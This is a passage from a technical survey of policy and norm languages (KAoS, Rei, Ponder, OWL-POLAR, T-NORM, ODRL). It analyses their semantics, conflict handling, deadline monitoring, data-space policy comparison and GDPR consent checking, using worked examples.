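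The second row is the most serious, because the KAoS version permits what the institute wanted to prevent. The code uses the DAML+OIL construct `toClass`. According to the definition in a copy of the vocabulary from Apache (2003), an action belongs to the class if every approval it has comes from a director, so an action with no approvals also belongs. The OWL reference from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) documents the same consequence for OWL's version of the construct.

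The same condition can also be too strict. In the third row, a dean's additional approval excludes the message from the class. Replacing `∀hasApproval.Director` with `∃hasApproval.Director` corrects both rows, because the class then requires at least one approval from a director, regardless of any other approvals.

The last two rows come from conditions that the KAoS version leaves out. It allows any students as recipients. Limiting them to the professor's own students would require comparing two people, which KAoS later did with role-value maps. The word "grade" appears only in the name of the class, and the wording of a name doesn't affect what a reasoner infers.

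A KAoS guard's response to an unapproved grade depends on how the guard treats a missing value. Tonti and colleagues say only that the guard checks whether an action falls within the range that a policy controls. Under the cautious rule that Uszok and colleagues adopted the same year, a missing value never matches a permission, so the guard would refuse the message. A guard that applied the class definition literally would allow the message.

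The cautious rule protects the institute when a professor tries to send a grade, but it does not correct the class definition. Tonti and colleagues consider it an advantage of KAoS that any DAML+OIL or OWL tool can analyse its policies independently. Such a tool would apply the definition without the guard's rule. If an auditor used one to check a message recorded as having no approvals, it would report that the policy permits the message, even though the guard would refuse it.

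The Rei and Ponder versions are also problematic because they attach the approval to the professor, so one approval could cover every grade the professor sends from then on. KAoS attaches the approval to the individual action. The English sentence allows both readings, and each translation uses one without noting the ambiguity.

In Rei, the conditions on encryption and data type do not refer to a particular message. `commType(encrypted)` is true or false for the whole knowledge base, so someone has to update that fact for each request. If a query names only the professor and the action, ordinary Prolog can satisfy `student(S, P)` with any of the professor's students, so the actual recipient may also go unchecked.

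In the Ponder version, the approval test calls a method on `s`, the professor's own object. The party that the rule restricts therefore reports on its own compliance, and a faulty or dishonest agent could return "true" without approval. The destination test also looks wrong. `select` produces the set of all the professor's students, and `==` compares the destination with that whole set. Read literally, the test would let a professor with thirty students send a grade only to all thirty at once. The table is based on the assumption that the test was meant to check whether the recipient belongs to the set.

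Each of the three versions grants a permission but omits the prohibition implied by "only", so unapproved messages are handled by the system's default. If KAoS or Ponder runs with a permissive default, the policy has no effect, and a professor could send grades unencrypted and without approval.

### The verdict of 2003

Tonti and colleagues compare Ponder with "Semantic Web languages", represented by KAoS and Rei, on four criteria.

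They favour the Semantic Web languages on *expressiveness*. An ontology can describe communication at any level of detail, and administrators can add concepts while the system runs. Someone writing a Ponder policy has to know the channel's name and interface in advance, so a policy about communication becomes one about access to a resource. If the institute installed a second messaging service with a different interface, it would need another Ponder policy, while the KAoS action class would already include encrypted messages on both services.

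They also favour the Semantic Web languages on *analysability*. An administrator can query the ontology to find every policy that involves the director's approval, or everyone who can read the database of grades. Ponder offers only predefined queries, and its developers translate policies into the event calculus to look for conflicts. Tonti and colleagues add that KAoS is easier to analyse than the other two languages because one class holds the sender, the action and its circumstances. Organisations that want to share policies must first agree on a common ontology if they use the Semantic Web languages, or on common interfaces if they use Ponder.

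Ponder is easier to use. Tonti and colleagues acknowledge that DAML+OIL is very difficult to read, with its long declarations and references to other files. KAoS hides this code behind a graphical editor, but someone must update the editor as the underlying ontologies change. Rei is more compact but requires some knowledge of logic programming.

Ponder also does better than KAoS and Rei on *enforceability*. A programmer can put a substitute object with the same interface in front of the communication channel, and that object checks the caller and the conditions before passing the message on. In KAoS, the programmer who writes the enforcer must understand both the action class and the platform, and may have to add code to the agents themselves. Rei has no enforcement, which Tonti and colleagues consider one of its main drawbacks for practical use.

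Each side is therefore better on two criteria. Tonti and colleagues still conclude that Semantic Web representations offer "more advantages than drawbacks", but they advise readers to choose according to the application. Their conclusion depends on how much expressiveness and analysis matter. A manager with a fixed network and a small staff could accept every comparison in the paper and still choose Ponder.

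There are other reasons for caution. Four of the six authors had helped build KAoS, and none had developed Ponder or Rei, although the other two had worked on a system that used Ponder's deployment model. The paper reports no running times, tests with administrators or counts of mistakes, and its authors say they hope to carry out more formal analyses. They list scalability among the requirements for any policy language but omit it from the final comparison.

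The paper's claim that richer semantics can reduce human error is hard to accept, because its KAoS example omits two conditions from a one-sentence policy and gets a third wrong. A formal definition does make mistakes easier to find, though someone still has to look for them. Description logic defines ∀ precisely enough for a reader to prove that KAoS's approval condition is faulty and to repair it by changing one symbol. In Ponder, whether the destination test is faulty depends partly on how the compiler treats `==`.

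### A wider review

De Coi and Olmedilla read the 2003 paper as an argument for ontologies because it showed their advantages so clearly. In their review, they compare twelve languages on eleven criteria and rate Ponder above KAoS in some respects and below it in others.

One criterion is whether a language has well-defined semantics, so that a policy means the same thing whatever software interprets it. De Coi and Olmedilla judge that KAoS and Rei meet this criterion and Ponder does not, but they assume that any language based on description logic or logic programming meets it. The grade policy is a counterexample to that assumption, because a cautious KAoS guard and an ordinary reasoner give different answers about an unapproved message.

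De Coi and Olmedilla credit Ponder and Rei with supporting delegation, but not KAoS. Tonti and colleagues state that KAoS builds delegation from its four basic policy types. De Coi and Olmedilla accept similar constructions in two other languages, Cassandra and Protune, so their verdict on KAoS seems too harsh.

They also point out that Ponder assumes the system has already established who the user is, a limit that the grade example does not show. The assumption is reasonable inside an institute that knows its professors, but it rules Ponder out where users are strangers. Unlike any of the three languages, Protune lets two strangers negotiate by disclosing their credentials and policies step by step. It can also explain why it refused a request and what the user would have to do to succeed.

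De Coi and Olmedilla advise choosing a policy language by purpose. They recommend a language such as XACML, a general-purpose standard for access control, for users who need compatibility with standards, and a research language such as KAoS or Rei for those who need features such as automatic conflict resolution. Like Tonti and colleagues, they compare the languages' features but do not take any measurements.

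### Ontologies for comparison, rules for decisions

Jeffrey Bradshaw, a developer of KAoS, and Lalana Kagal, who developed Rei, later worked with Toninelli and other colleagues on *Rule-based and Ontology-based Policies*, which discusses combining the two approaches. It is more specific than the 2003 paper about what each language cannot do.

Their example is an airport. Alice, who is waiting for a flight, will share music files from her laptop with anyone who is in the same place as she is. The rule has to compare two locations that nobody knows until a request arrives:

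```
permitted(Y, accessFiles(X))  if  location(X, L) and location(Y, L)
```

Rei can state this directly, while KAoS needs its role-value maps.

Rei has the opposite weakness. Its engine can use facts about travellers and printers from an ontology, but its policies remain outside the ontology, so a reasoner cannot classify or compare them. A traveller cannot ask which policies apply to the printer at her gate, so she can only try to print and see whether the engine refuses. For the same reason, Rei finds conflicts only case by case. These admissions weaken the 2003 verdict that "Semantic Web languages" as a group had advantages in analysis, because those advantages belonged mainly to KAoS.

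The airport paper gives more evidence that experts easily make mistakes in OWL. One policy lets customers of the Sky Team airlines use a printer if they are near gates 31 to 57. The KAoS version in the paper restricts which printer they use but not where they are. It also gives only necessary conditions for being a Sky Team customer, so a reasoner could never conclude from a traveller's airline that she is one.

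Toninelli and colleagues propose keeping each policy in two forms. A description in OWL lets software classify policies and compare them in advance. A logic programming rule decides each request when it arrives, using values available only then. They illustrate this with Bob, a user who wants to exchange music without draining his battery on requests that others will refuse.

1. Bob's device asks nearby devices to disclose their policies on file sharing.
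2. Alice's laptop uses the OWL descriptions to find the relevant policy and sends it to him.
3. Bob's device compares her policy with his own and looks for conflicts.
4. Bob requests a file. Alice's laptop applies the rule to their current locations and either grants or refuses the request.

Bob may still be refused at the last step, but he knows the condition in advance. If he is stuck in a long check-in queue, he can look for someone whose policy does not depend on location.

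The paper oversimplifies the third step. Bob concludes that there is no conflict because his own policy contains no condition about location. But a policy that banned all file sharing would also contain no such condition, and it would conflict with Alice's permission everywhere. The comparison has to consider whether each policy permits or forbids the action, as it does in KAoS.

The grade policy shows how the division of labour could work. For messages with one sender and one recipient, the two forms might be:

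```
GradeMessage ≡ EncryptedCommunication ⊓ ∃hasContent.Grade
               ⊓ ∃performedBy.Professor ⊓ ∃hasApproval.Director

permitted(M)  if  GradeMessage(M) and performedBy(M, P)
                  and hasDestination(M, S) and student(S, P)
```

If someone later bans the release of grades before the examination board meets, a reasoner can use the class to find the conflict before any professor sends a grade. The class does not specify whose student the recipient is, so it includes every message the rule permits but may also produce false alarms. The rule checks the relationship between professor and student when the professor sends the message.

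Toninelli and colleagues acknowledge that linking description logic to rules is complex. They point to work by Benjamin Grosof, Ian Horrocks and others, who showed in 2003 that a restricted part of description logic can be translated into rules. The restrictions affect the grade policy. One approval from a director is enough for a rule to establish `∃hasApproval.Director`. Establishing `∀hasApproval.Director` would require showing that no other kind of approval exists, which a simple rule without negation cannot do. The corrected condition therefore translates into a rule, but the condition published in 2003 does not. Rules that use negation as failure may also give a different result from the OWL description when a fact is missing.

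The airport paper proposes a direction for research but no working system. In *Proteus*, Toninelli, Montanari and colleagues (2007) developed the idea into a policy model that uses both ontologies and rules to adapt policies when circumstances change. Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari explain in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems* that each Proteus policy permits or requires actions while the conditions of a particular context hold. The information about that context must therefore be reliable, since a faulty location sensor could give a stranger access. Their survey, which cites work from as late as 2013, repeats the 2003 comparison of Ponder with ontologies, including the drawbacks. It also reports that policy management still had no real large-scale deployment and no commonly accepted policy language.

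## OWL-POLAR: norms with conditions and expiry

A hospital robot's duty to deliver blood begins with an emergency call and should lapse if the ward withdraws the call. Sensoy, Norman, Vasconcelos and Sycara designed OWL-POLAR (2012) for conditional norms like this one. Fornara and Colombetti (2019), in *Using Semantic Web Technologies and Production Rules for Reasoning on Obligations*, explain that OWL-POLAR represents the current state of the world in an OWL ontology and queries it to find which norms apply. This resembles the combination that Toninelli and colleagues proposed, but it uses queries instead of logic programming rules.

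### One norm from activation to expiry

A conditional norm has five parts. For the blood delivery, they might look like this in simplified notation:

```
activation   EmergencyCall(c), fromWard(c, w), assignedTo(c, r)
modality     obligation
addressee    r
action       BloodDelivery(d), performedBy(d, r), into(d, w), answers(d, c)
expiry       Withdrawn(c)
```

The single letters are variables. OWL-POLAR represents the activation condition and the action as formulas of this type, then translates them into SPARQL, the standard query language for Semantic Web data.

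1. Ward 3 makes an emergency call, c9, and a dispatcher assigns it to robot7. The system adds both facts to the ontology.
2. The activation query finds one answer, in which c is c9, w is ward3 and r is robot7. The robot now has an obligation to bring blood to Ward 3. A call from Ward 5 would produce a second answer and a separate obligation.
3. The system fills these values into the query for the action. If the query finds a matching delivery, robot7 has fulfilled its obligation. Under a prohibition, a match would mean a violation.
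4. If the ward withdraws the call first, the obligation expires and the robot has done nothing wrong.

The condition `answers(d, c)` links the delivery to the call. Without it, yesterday's delivery to Ward 3 would fulfil today's obligation, because nothing else in the formula depends on when the delivery took place.

In the example, the robot never violates its obligation, because the norm omits the five-minute limit. Fornara and Colombetti write that OWL-POLAR has "no treatment of time". Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021) point out in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* that an obligation without a deadline cannot be violated, and so gives an agent no incentive to act. Expiry cannot replace a deadline, because if every unfulfilled obligation counted as violated when it expired, the robot would be at fault whenever a ward withdrew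 a call.

Supporting conditions at all was an advance on some earlier work. Vasconcelos and Norman had worked with Lam and Guerin on a system that linked an agent directly to an action through a property such as "obliged". Fornara and Colombetti (2010), in *Representation and Monitoring of Commitments and Norms using OWL*, object that such a link makes conditions and deadlines very hard to express. It also gives no way to tell which norm an agent has violated, or how many times.

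### Testing for conflict in an imaginary state

OWL-POLAR also aims to anticipate conflicts between norms and to avoid or resolve them. For norms written as lists of conditions, one way to anticipate a conflict is to construct the smallest imaginary state in which both norms apply, then check whether their actions clash. Suppose the hospital adds a second norm:

```
activation   Quarantined(v), DeliveryRobot(q)
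modality     prohibition
addressee    q
action       Entry(e), performedBy(e, q), into(e, v)
expiry       Cleared(v)
```

The ontology defines every blood delivery as a kind of entry. The test has four steps.

1. **Build the state.** Invent a robot r0, a ward w0 and a call c0, and add only the facts that the two activation conditions require. The call comes from w0 and is assigned to r0, r0 is a delivery robot, and w0 is under quarantine. Both norms must refer to the same robot and ward, since otherwise they could not clash.
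2. **Check that the state is possible.** If the ontology ruled out emergency calls from quarantined wards, the reasoner would find a contradiction and the test would end there.
3. **Check that neither norm has expired.** Nothing in the state shows that the ward has withdrawn the call or that anyone has cleared the ward.
4. **Compare the actions.** Add a delivery d0 that does what the obligation requires and nothing more. It is an entry by r0 into w0, so it matches the prohibition. The robot cannot fulfil its obligation without violating the prohibition.

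One imaginary state can represent many real ones because conclusions drawn in OWL still hold when new facts are added. Whatever else is true in the hospital, the delivery still matches the prohibition. Only facts that cause one of the norms to expire could prevent the clash.

The imaginary state can also express that the robot enters the same ward that made the call, which KAoS's action classes can express only with role-value maps. Using the name w0 in both places is enough. But the test does not determine whether any sequence of events could lead to the state, a question Bandara and colleagues addressed with the event calculus.

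Another difference is how much two actions must overlap to conflict. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) gives an example in which drivers must pay £3 at the parking meter and the government then bans cash payments. Some meter payments are in cash, so the two classes of action overlap, and a test for overlap would report a conflict at every meter, even though a driver who can pay by card can obey both rules. A test on the imaginary state correctly finds no conflict, because the payment that the obligation requires need not be in cash.

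However, in Robaldo and Pozzato's example, one meter in Sketty accepts only cash. A driver who parks there has to break one of the two norms. The smallest imaginary state omits this fact, so the test misses the conflict until someone adds the fact. Robaldo and Pozzato hope that local authorities will publish such data in a standard form, so that software can warn legislators where people cannot comply with a new law. They also argue that nobody should punish the driver in Sketty, who could not comply with both norms.

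The test depends on distinguishing conflicts from contradictions. Robaldo and Pozzato describe a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside, where one norm obliges people to leave and another obliges them to stay. They consider this situation unfortunate but possible, and people in it will have to violate one of the norms. In standard deontic logic, such a pair of norms is a contradiction, so the test would reject the imaginary state at step 2 instead of finding a clash at step 4. Robaldo and Pozzato also criticise most logics that do tolerate conflicts, because these accept conflicting norms as consistent without marking them as conflicts, so a legislator would not learn that the norms need repair.

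### Why deadlines need code outside OWL

Fornara and Colombetti (2010) identified two weaknesses in how OWL handles deadlines. OWL has no operators for time, so it cannot express "before" or "until" directly. Under its open-world assumption, a missing record of payment does not prove that nobody paid. To conclude that someone has missed a deadline, a system must establish both that the time has passed and that the action did not happen.

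Fornara and Colombetti's solution combined OWL with two additions. SWRL, a rule language that extends OWL, can compare numbers such as dates. A Java program keeps track of time and decides when to treat missing facts as false. Their main example is a contract for repairing a vehicle, under which the client must send the vehicle within three days of accepting. The ontology represents this duty with a *temporal proposition*, a statement that an action happens within a given interval. The proposition can be true, false or still undefined. If the client accepts on day 0, the system repeats these steps every day:

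1. The Java program adds the new day to the ontology, along with any events since the last update.
2. The reasoner applies the OWL definitions and SWRL rules. If the client sends the vehicle on day 0, 1 or 2, the proposition becomes true and the client has fulfilled the duty.
3. The program asks the reasoner for every proposition it can prove true, and defines a class called KIsTrue as containing exactly those propositions.

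When day 3 arrives, a rule checks whether the proposition belongs to KIsTrue. If it does not, the rule makes it false and the client has violated the duty. The reasoner can conclude this because KIsTrue, unlike an ordinary OWL class, is a complete list. A prohibition's proposition instead becomes false if the forbidden action happens during the interval, and true if the interval ends without it.

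This method assumes that the program receives a prompt report of every action. It dates each event to the current update, so if the client sends a vehicle on day 2 but the program receives the report on day 4, the vehicle counts as late. Entering the correct date instead would make the ontology inconsistent, because the SWRL rules would make the proposition both true and false.

The formal contract also differs from the English one on when the repair company owes a report. The English contract requires the company to send one within 30 days if the vehicle arrives. The ontology makes this duty conditional on the same temporal proposition that represents the client's duty, and that proposition is true only if the client sent the vehicle within three days. Under the formal contract, a company that receives the vehicle on day 4 therefore owes no report.

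Another norm forbids the company from using parts whose brand differs from the vehicle's. The system monitors only what the two parties can observe of each other, so it relies on the company's report for the brand of the parts. A company could violate the norm undetected by misreporting the brand.

In 2010, Fornara and Colombetti claimed significant performance improvements over their earlier event calculus system but gave no figures. By 2019 they had concluded that combining OWL and Java did not scale well enough for real applications.

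### Deadlines and expiry dates

*Specifying and Monitoring Obligations in Open Multiagent Systems using Semantic Web Technology* (Fornara, 2011) separates a norm's deadline from its expiry. For example, Marco must pay Luca five euros within two days of receiving a book from him, under an arrangement that expires after three months. Marco owes nothing if Luca delivers the book in the fourth month, but if Luca delivers it a day before the arrangement expires, Marco still has two days to pay. Expiry prevents new activations but does not cancel existing obligations. Likewise, an employer's duty to pay a salary every month for a year is activated twelve times, and the last payment remains due after the year ends.

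The required action is a class, so Marco can comply by performing any action in that class. A bank transfer counts because the ontology defines it as a kind of payment. An obligation can also include alternatives, such as paying Luca five euros or giving six to Unicef. If the reasoner can prove that the class of activating events is empty, an agent can determine in advance that the obligation will never apply.

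This flexibility makes the ontology harder to maintain. Each obligation needs its own four logical statements to determine when it is activated, cancelled, fulfilled or violated. Whenever an event activates an obligation that could apply again, an outside program has to make a new copy of it.

Handling time is still awkward. Fornara's rule calculates a deadline by taking the day of the year on which the obligation began and adding the number of days allowed. If Marco receives his book on 30 December, day 364 of an ordinary year, and is allowed two days, the rule sets his deadline at day 366, which does not exist in that year.

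### Rules that change the state

The 2019 system uses *production rules*, which have the form "if these conditions hold, take these actions". The actions can add or delete stored facts, so a rule can move an obligation from one state to another. An obligation starts as conditional and becomes active when its trigger occurs. It then becomes fulfilled if the agent acts in time, or violated if the deadline passes. A conditional obligation becomes cancelled if it expires before its trigger occurs. Each of these changes has its own production rule.

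Fornara and Colombetti ran the rules on Jena, a software toolkit for Semantic Web data. When a program deletes a fact, Jena normally withdraws every conclusion drawn from it. This suits logical reasoning but would undo the changes of state, because the rule that activates an obligation also deletes the fact that it was conditional. They therefore wrote their own operation for adding facts that survive such deletions.

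Prohibitions have an additional state, *suspended*. In one example, Bob may not listen to the Beatles until the end of 2020, but if he pays five euros he may listen to up to ten songs in the next 48 hours. His payment suspends the prohibition until he has used up the songs or the time. An error in the published rules would prevent this suspension, because one rule labels Bob's permission "valid" while the rule that suspends the prohibition requires a permission labelled "active".

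The 2021 system, T-NORM, lets an author write a norm once for everyone it covers. Vehicle owners must pay six euros within 24 hours if their vehicle enters Milan's limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. T-NORM turns this norm into three production rules:

- When a vehicle enters during those hours, create an obligation for its owner and calculate the deadline.
- When someone pays Milan six euros for that entry before the deadline, mark the obligation as fulfilled.
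- When the deadline passes and the obligation is unfulfilled, mark it as violated.

The first rule creates a new obligation, which was a problem for the 2010 system because neither OWL nor standard SWRL can add a new individual to an ontology. In T-NORM, an OWL reasoner runs after each new event and works out what kinds of action have taken place. The production rules then use its results and treat missing facts as false. Alternating these two steps removes the need for special classes such as KIsTrue. An author can also exempt ambulances from a norm already in force by adding a separate exception that takes priority over it, without rewriting the norm.

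T-NORM treats prohibitions as more than obligations not to act. For example, Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release. A library fulfils an obligation by performing the required action once, but it complies with this prohibition only if it reaches the end of the two years without lending the DVD.

Fornara and colleagues tested T-NORM with a Java prototype. They translated the norms into Jena's rules by hand and reported no running times. Other researchers have also supplemented OWL. Gandon, Governatori and Villata (2017), whose work is included in Robaldo and Pozzato's review, add SPARQL rules because OWL lacks support for time and for norms that override one another. Anim, Robaldo and Wyner (2024) use another rule language that includes SPARQL, because some norms require a system to calculate totals as well as compare times.

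T-NORM can detect a conflict between norms only when it arises during monitoring or a simulation. Fornara and colleagues planned to study how OWL-POLAR anticipates conflicts, but deadlines would complicate any test for conflicts in advance. If a robot must deliver supplies to a ward within an hour but may not enter until the ward's quarantine ends in ten minutes, the obligation and the prohibition are both active now, yet the robot can comply with both by waiting.

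## ODRL and data protection law

Nicoletta Fornara, whose work on monitoring deadlines led to T-NORM, has also worked on the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a more widely used policy language. ODRL began as a way to write licences for digital content such as music and e-books, and people now also use it for data licences, privacy policies and access rules. W3C published version 2.2 as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, in February 2018.

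W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines three kinds of rule. A *permission* allows an action on an *asset*, such as a song or a set of data. A *prohibition* disallows an action, and a *duty* requires one. What a duty means depends on where the author puts it:

- Inside a permission, it is a condition for using the permission, such as a fee.
- Directly inside the policy, it is an ordinary obligation.
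- Inside a prohibition, it is a *remedy*. One example forbids a company to index some data and requires it to anonymise the data if it does so anyway.
- Inside another duty, it is a *consequence*. In another example, a person who fails to delete a document must pay ten euros to charity and still delete it.

Remedies and consequences are duties that arise from the breach of another rule. Standard deontic logic handles such duties poorly. They also fit badly with ODRL's glossary, which defines a prohibition as the "inability" to perform an action, because a remedy is useful only if someone can perform the prohibited action. ODRL has no counterpart to Rei's dispensation.

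Any rule can have *constraints*, each of which compares two values, such as today's date and the last day of a licence. A *refinement* has the same form but narrows the action, for example to printing at no more than 1,200 dots per inch. A policy can be an *offer*, which states terms but grants nothing, or an *agreement*, which grants its permissions to a named party.

### Five euros on Sunday

The two official ODRL documents explain in ordinary English what policies mean. A W3C group is drafting a more exact account, W3C's *formal semantics*, which describes how software should evaluate a policy and gives test cases. One of them concerns this agreement, shown here in simplified notation:

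```
permission
  assigner  Sony
  assignee  Billie
  action    play
  target    1999.mp3
  duty
    action      pay 5 euros
    constraint  day of the week = Sunday
```

The policy allows Billie to play a song if she pays five euros, and it links the payment to Sunday in some way. It does not specify whether she must pay on a Sunday or must have paid before she listens on a Sunday. It also does not specify whether she may listen on other days.

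The draft treats the constraint as a switch for the duty. If Billie plays the song on a Tuesday, the duty is inactive and she owes nothing. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth adopted a different definition in 2025. They restate it in *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, a paper for a W3C workshop in July 2026. Under their definition, Billie fulfils the duty only if she plays the song on a Sunday and has already paid, so she can never play it on a Tuesday. A third definition appears in Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, where the constraint applies to the payment itself. The three definitions give these results:

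| What Billie does | W3C draft | Bonatti and colleagues | Salas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays on Tuesday, never paid | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Plays on Sunday, never paid | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Plays on Sunday, paid on a Wednesday | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Plays on Tuesday, paid the Sunday before | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

The definitions agree on only one of these four cases, the one in which Billie plays the song on a Sunday without ever having paid. Bonatti and colleagues recognise that their reading is one of several. They note that the standard's wording supports it, since a duty counts as fulfilled only "if all constraints are satisfied", but that some of the standard's examples seem to rely on the switch.

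The sources also differ on who has to pay. Under the Recommendation, a duty that names no parties inherits them from the permission that contains it, so Billie must pay. Under the W3C draft, anyone may pay, because a company might pay for its employees. The draft is supposed to be subordinate to the Recommendation, so one of the two documents will have to change. If a duty names several people, Bonatti and colleagues find three plausible meanings: all of them must act together, any one of them may act for the rest, or each must act separately. A policy author might want the first for approving a contract, the second for paying a bill and the third for registering as a user, but ODRL provides no way to choose between them.

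All three definitions let Billie pay once and play the song forever. This suits a website that asks people to register before reading its pages, but a pay-per-view service needs a new payment each time. The standard also describes a duty inside a permission as a precondition, which excludes duties that come later. In a data protection example from Bonatti and colleagues, a company may collect personal data but must delete it within a month. Perhaps the standard requires only that the company agree beforehand to delete the data, but ODRL cannot record such an agreement.

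The policy does not mention copying the song, and the 2018 standard sets no default for actions that a policy leaves out. Bonatti et al. and Salas et al. both forbid such actions, while the W3C draft leaves the default to a software setting. With a default, it also matters which actions a policy governs. Billie's payment, for example, goes through her bank, which has its own policies. If Sony's policy forbids every action it does not mention, then read literally it also forbids everything else Billie does.

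### When rules conflict

ODRL offers three strategies for a conflict between a permission and a prohibition. With `perm` the permission prevails, and with `prohibit` the prohibition does. With `invalid`, the default, a conflict voids the whole policy.

ODRL's default way of handling conflicts causes trouble for one of the most common forms of rule, a general permission with an exception. Suppose a photographer lets a magazine use a picture but not print it. The two rules conflict because ODRL treats printing as a kind of use. Unless the photographer has chosen another conflict strategy, the whole policy is void. What the magazine may do then depends on the system's own default, and a permissive default would allow it to print the picture.

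The `perm` strategy does not help the photographer either, because the general permission would override the ban. Bonatti and colleagues observe that prohibitions are useless under `perm` if the system forbids unmentioned actions. An action is then allowed if and only if it has a permission, regardless of any ban.

Each conflict strategy applies to a whole policy, whereas Rei lets an author rank individual rules. If a policy inherits rules from another policy with a different strategy, any conflict between rules voids the combined policy. Communities that need finer control can define more strategies in a *profile*, an extension of ODRL's vocabulary, but software that does not recognise the profile must stop processing the policy.

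In ODRL's hierarchy of actions, displaying something is a kind of playing it. Salas and colleagues consider it debatable whether a ban on playing also bans displaying, so they extend permissions, but not prohibitions, to more specific actions. The Recommendation seems to settle the point, because it states that narrower actions inherit both.

### Policies as database queries

Researchers have tried to give ODRL a precise meaning since its early versions. In *A Formal Foundation for ODRL* (2006), Pucella and Weissman translated part of the language into first-order logic. They proved that a program can always decide whether a set of statements implies a permission, but that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Towards Formal Semantics for ODRL Policies*, written for version 2.1, Steyskal and Polleres later explored the ambiguities that arise from dependencies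 among actions.

Salas and colleagues turn a policy into a database query. They represent what has happened as a table of events, with columns for the time, the action, the actor, the asset and any other detail a rule might mention. A rule *matches* an event if the event meets all its conditions. For a basic policy made up of permissions P, prohibitions F and obligations O, the events violate the policy in any of three cases:

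- some event matches no permission in P;
- some event matches a prohibition in F;
- some obligation in O matches no event.

Anyone with ordinary database software can run these tests. The tests treat an event that is not in the table as one that did not happen, which avoids the trouble that OWL's open-world assumption causes with missed deadlines. But unlike T-NORM, they do not distinguish between active and violated obligations. Because they do not refer to the current time, they count an unfulfilled obligation as violated even when Billie still has a week to fulfil it. An operator would have to wait for the deadline before running the query.

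The first test also means that an action can fulfil an obligation yet violate the policy that imposed it. Salas and colleagues give the example of a policy that obliges Bob to read a book by a certain time. Bob reads it in time but violates the policy because no rule permits him to read it. As in Ponder and Rei, an obligation does not include permission. Bonatti and colleagues instead treat any action that fulfils an obligation as complying with the policy that imposed it, although the action may still violate someone else's policy.

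Another of the paper's examples contains a mistake in its explanation. Alice may print the book only after Bob has read it, and the paper concludes that she printed it too early. According to its own table of events, Alice first printed a picture, then printed the book after Bob had read it. The definition itself gives the right answer here.

### Matching offers and requests

Much of the recent interest in ODRL comes from *data spaces*, networks in which organisations share data but keep control over how others use it. The European Commission supports several of them. Cimmino and Fornara (2025) report that, in discussions by bodies such as the International Data Spaces Association and Gaia-X, ODRL has become a recommended standard for building data spaces.

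Each participant exchanges data through software called a connector. Before any transfer, the connector must check whether the provider's offer is compatible with the consumer's request. Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues point out in *Formal Semantics and Foundational Grounding for Comparable ODRL Policies in Dataspace* that ODRL does not define how to compare two policies.

Salas and colleagues propose that a request is acceptable if every course of events that satisfies it also satisfies the offer. Suppose a hospital offers a laboratory permission to copy its scans until the end of 2027 and requires a report of the findings. The laboratory asks to copy the scans until June 2027. Comparing this request with the offer takes two steps.

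1. Everything the request permits must fall within what the offer permits. Copying until June falls within copying until December, so the request passes.
2. Each obligation in the offer must have a counterpart in the request that is at least as strict. The laboratory has not undertaken to report anything, so the request fails.

If the laboratory adds a duty to report, the two policies are compatible but still not equivalent. Salas and colleagues also define a stricter test, under which the policies would conflict because the laboratory asked for less than it could have had. They use a program based on their method to help buyers and sellers negotiate policies in data marketplaces, as part of the UPCAST project.

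Comparing policies is harder when several rules together cover something that none covers alone. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) gives an example with ages. One rule covers people over 18 and up to 33, or over 33 and under 65. Another covers people over 21 and under 45. The first rule covers everyone the second does, but a program that compares the second rule with each part of the first separately will miss this, because neither part contains the whole of the second range.

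They solve this by cutting both rules at every number that appears in either. The second rule becomes three pieces: ages between 21 and 33, exactly 33, and between 33 and 45. The first rule becomes seven pieces, which include those three. The program then only has to check whether each piece of one rule is identical to some piece of the other. The same procedure can remove prohibitions. If the system forbids unmentioned actions, the program cuts the forbidden pieces out of the permissions and discards the prohibitions, much as KAoS did in harmonisation.

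The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of attributes but only linearly with the number of different values for each. For example, if a rule also limits the date and the number of copies, and each of the three ranges breaks into seven pieces, the result is 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 rules. The method also excludes duties, remedies and consequences, so it could not compare Sony's agreement with anyone else's.

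These comparisons treat every name as distinct. If the hospital permits "research" and the laboratory asks to do "cancer research", the program will find a conflict unless an earlier step has added a permission for each kind of research. Salas and colleagues describe such a step, which uses an ontology to write out the implied permissions.

W3C's *ODRL Initiative* still lists both the official formal semantics and a profile for data spaces as drafts. In an April 2026 version of the semantics, the section on what an evaluator should report contained only a note that it had yet to be written. W3C held its workshop in July 2026 to plan the next phases of standardisation. Until W3C settles the open questions, two connectors can both follow the 2018 text and still disagree about whether a transfer may go ahead.

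### Consent as a class of operations

Rules on data often come from law as well as from the data's owner. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process personal data only on certain grounds, such as the person's consent. De Vos, Kirrane and colleagues (2019) translated ODRL policies into logic programs to check them against regulations such as the GDPR. *Real-time Reasoning in OWL2 for GDPR Compliance* (2020), by Piero Bonatti, Ioffredo, Petrova, Sauro and Siahaan, was part of an EU project called SPECIAL. As Robaldo and Pozzato explain, it instead uses subsumption in OWL 2, representing a person's consent as one class of operations and a company's policy as another. The company complies if its class lies entirely within the person's.

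Suppose a company sells heart monitors, and a patient called Ana agrees that it may use data about her heart for her care and keep the data for up to a year. The company plans two kinds of processing. A simplified encoding might look like this:

```
Consent  ≡ ∃data.HeartData ⊓ ∃purpose.Care ⊓ ∃daysKept.[0, 365]

Alerts   ≡ ∃data.HeartRate ⊓ ∃purpose.EmergencyAlert ⊓ ∃daysKept.[0, 30]
Adverts  ≡ ∃data.HeartRate ⊓ ∃purpose.Advertising ⊓ ∃daysKept.[0, 30]
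```

To check the alerts, the reasoner compares the descriptions of Alerts and Consent one property at a time. The ontology defines heart rate as a kind of heart data and an emergency alert as a kind of care, and 30 days fall within 365. The reasoner can therefore prove Alerts ⊑ Consent, which means that every possible alert is within Ana's consent.

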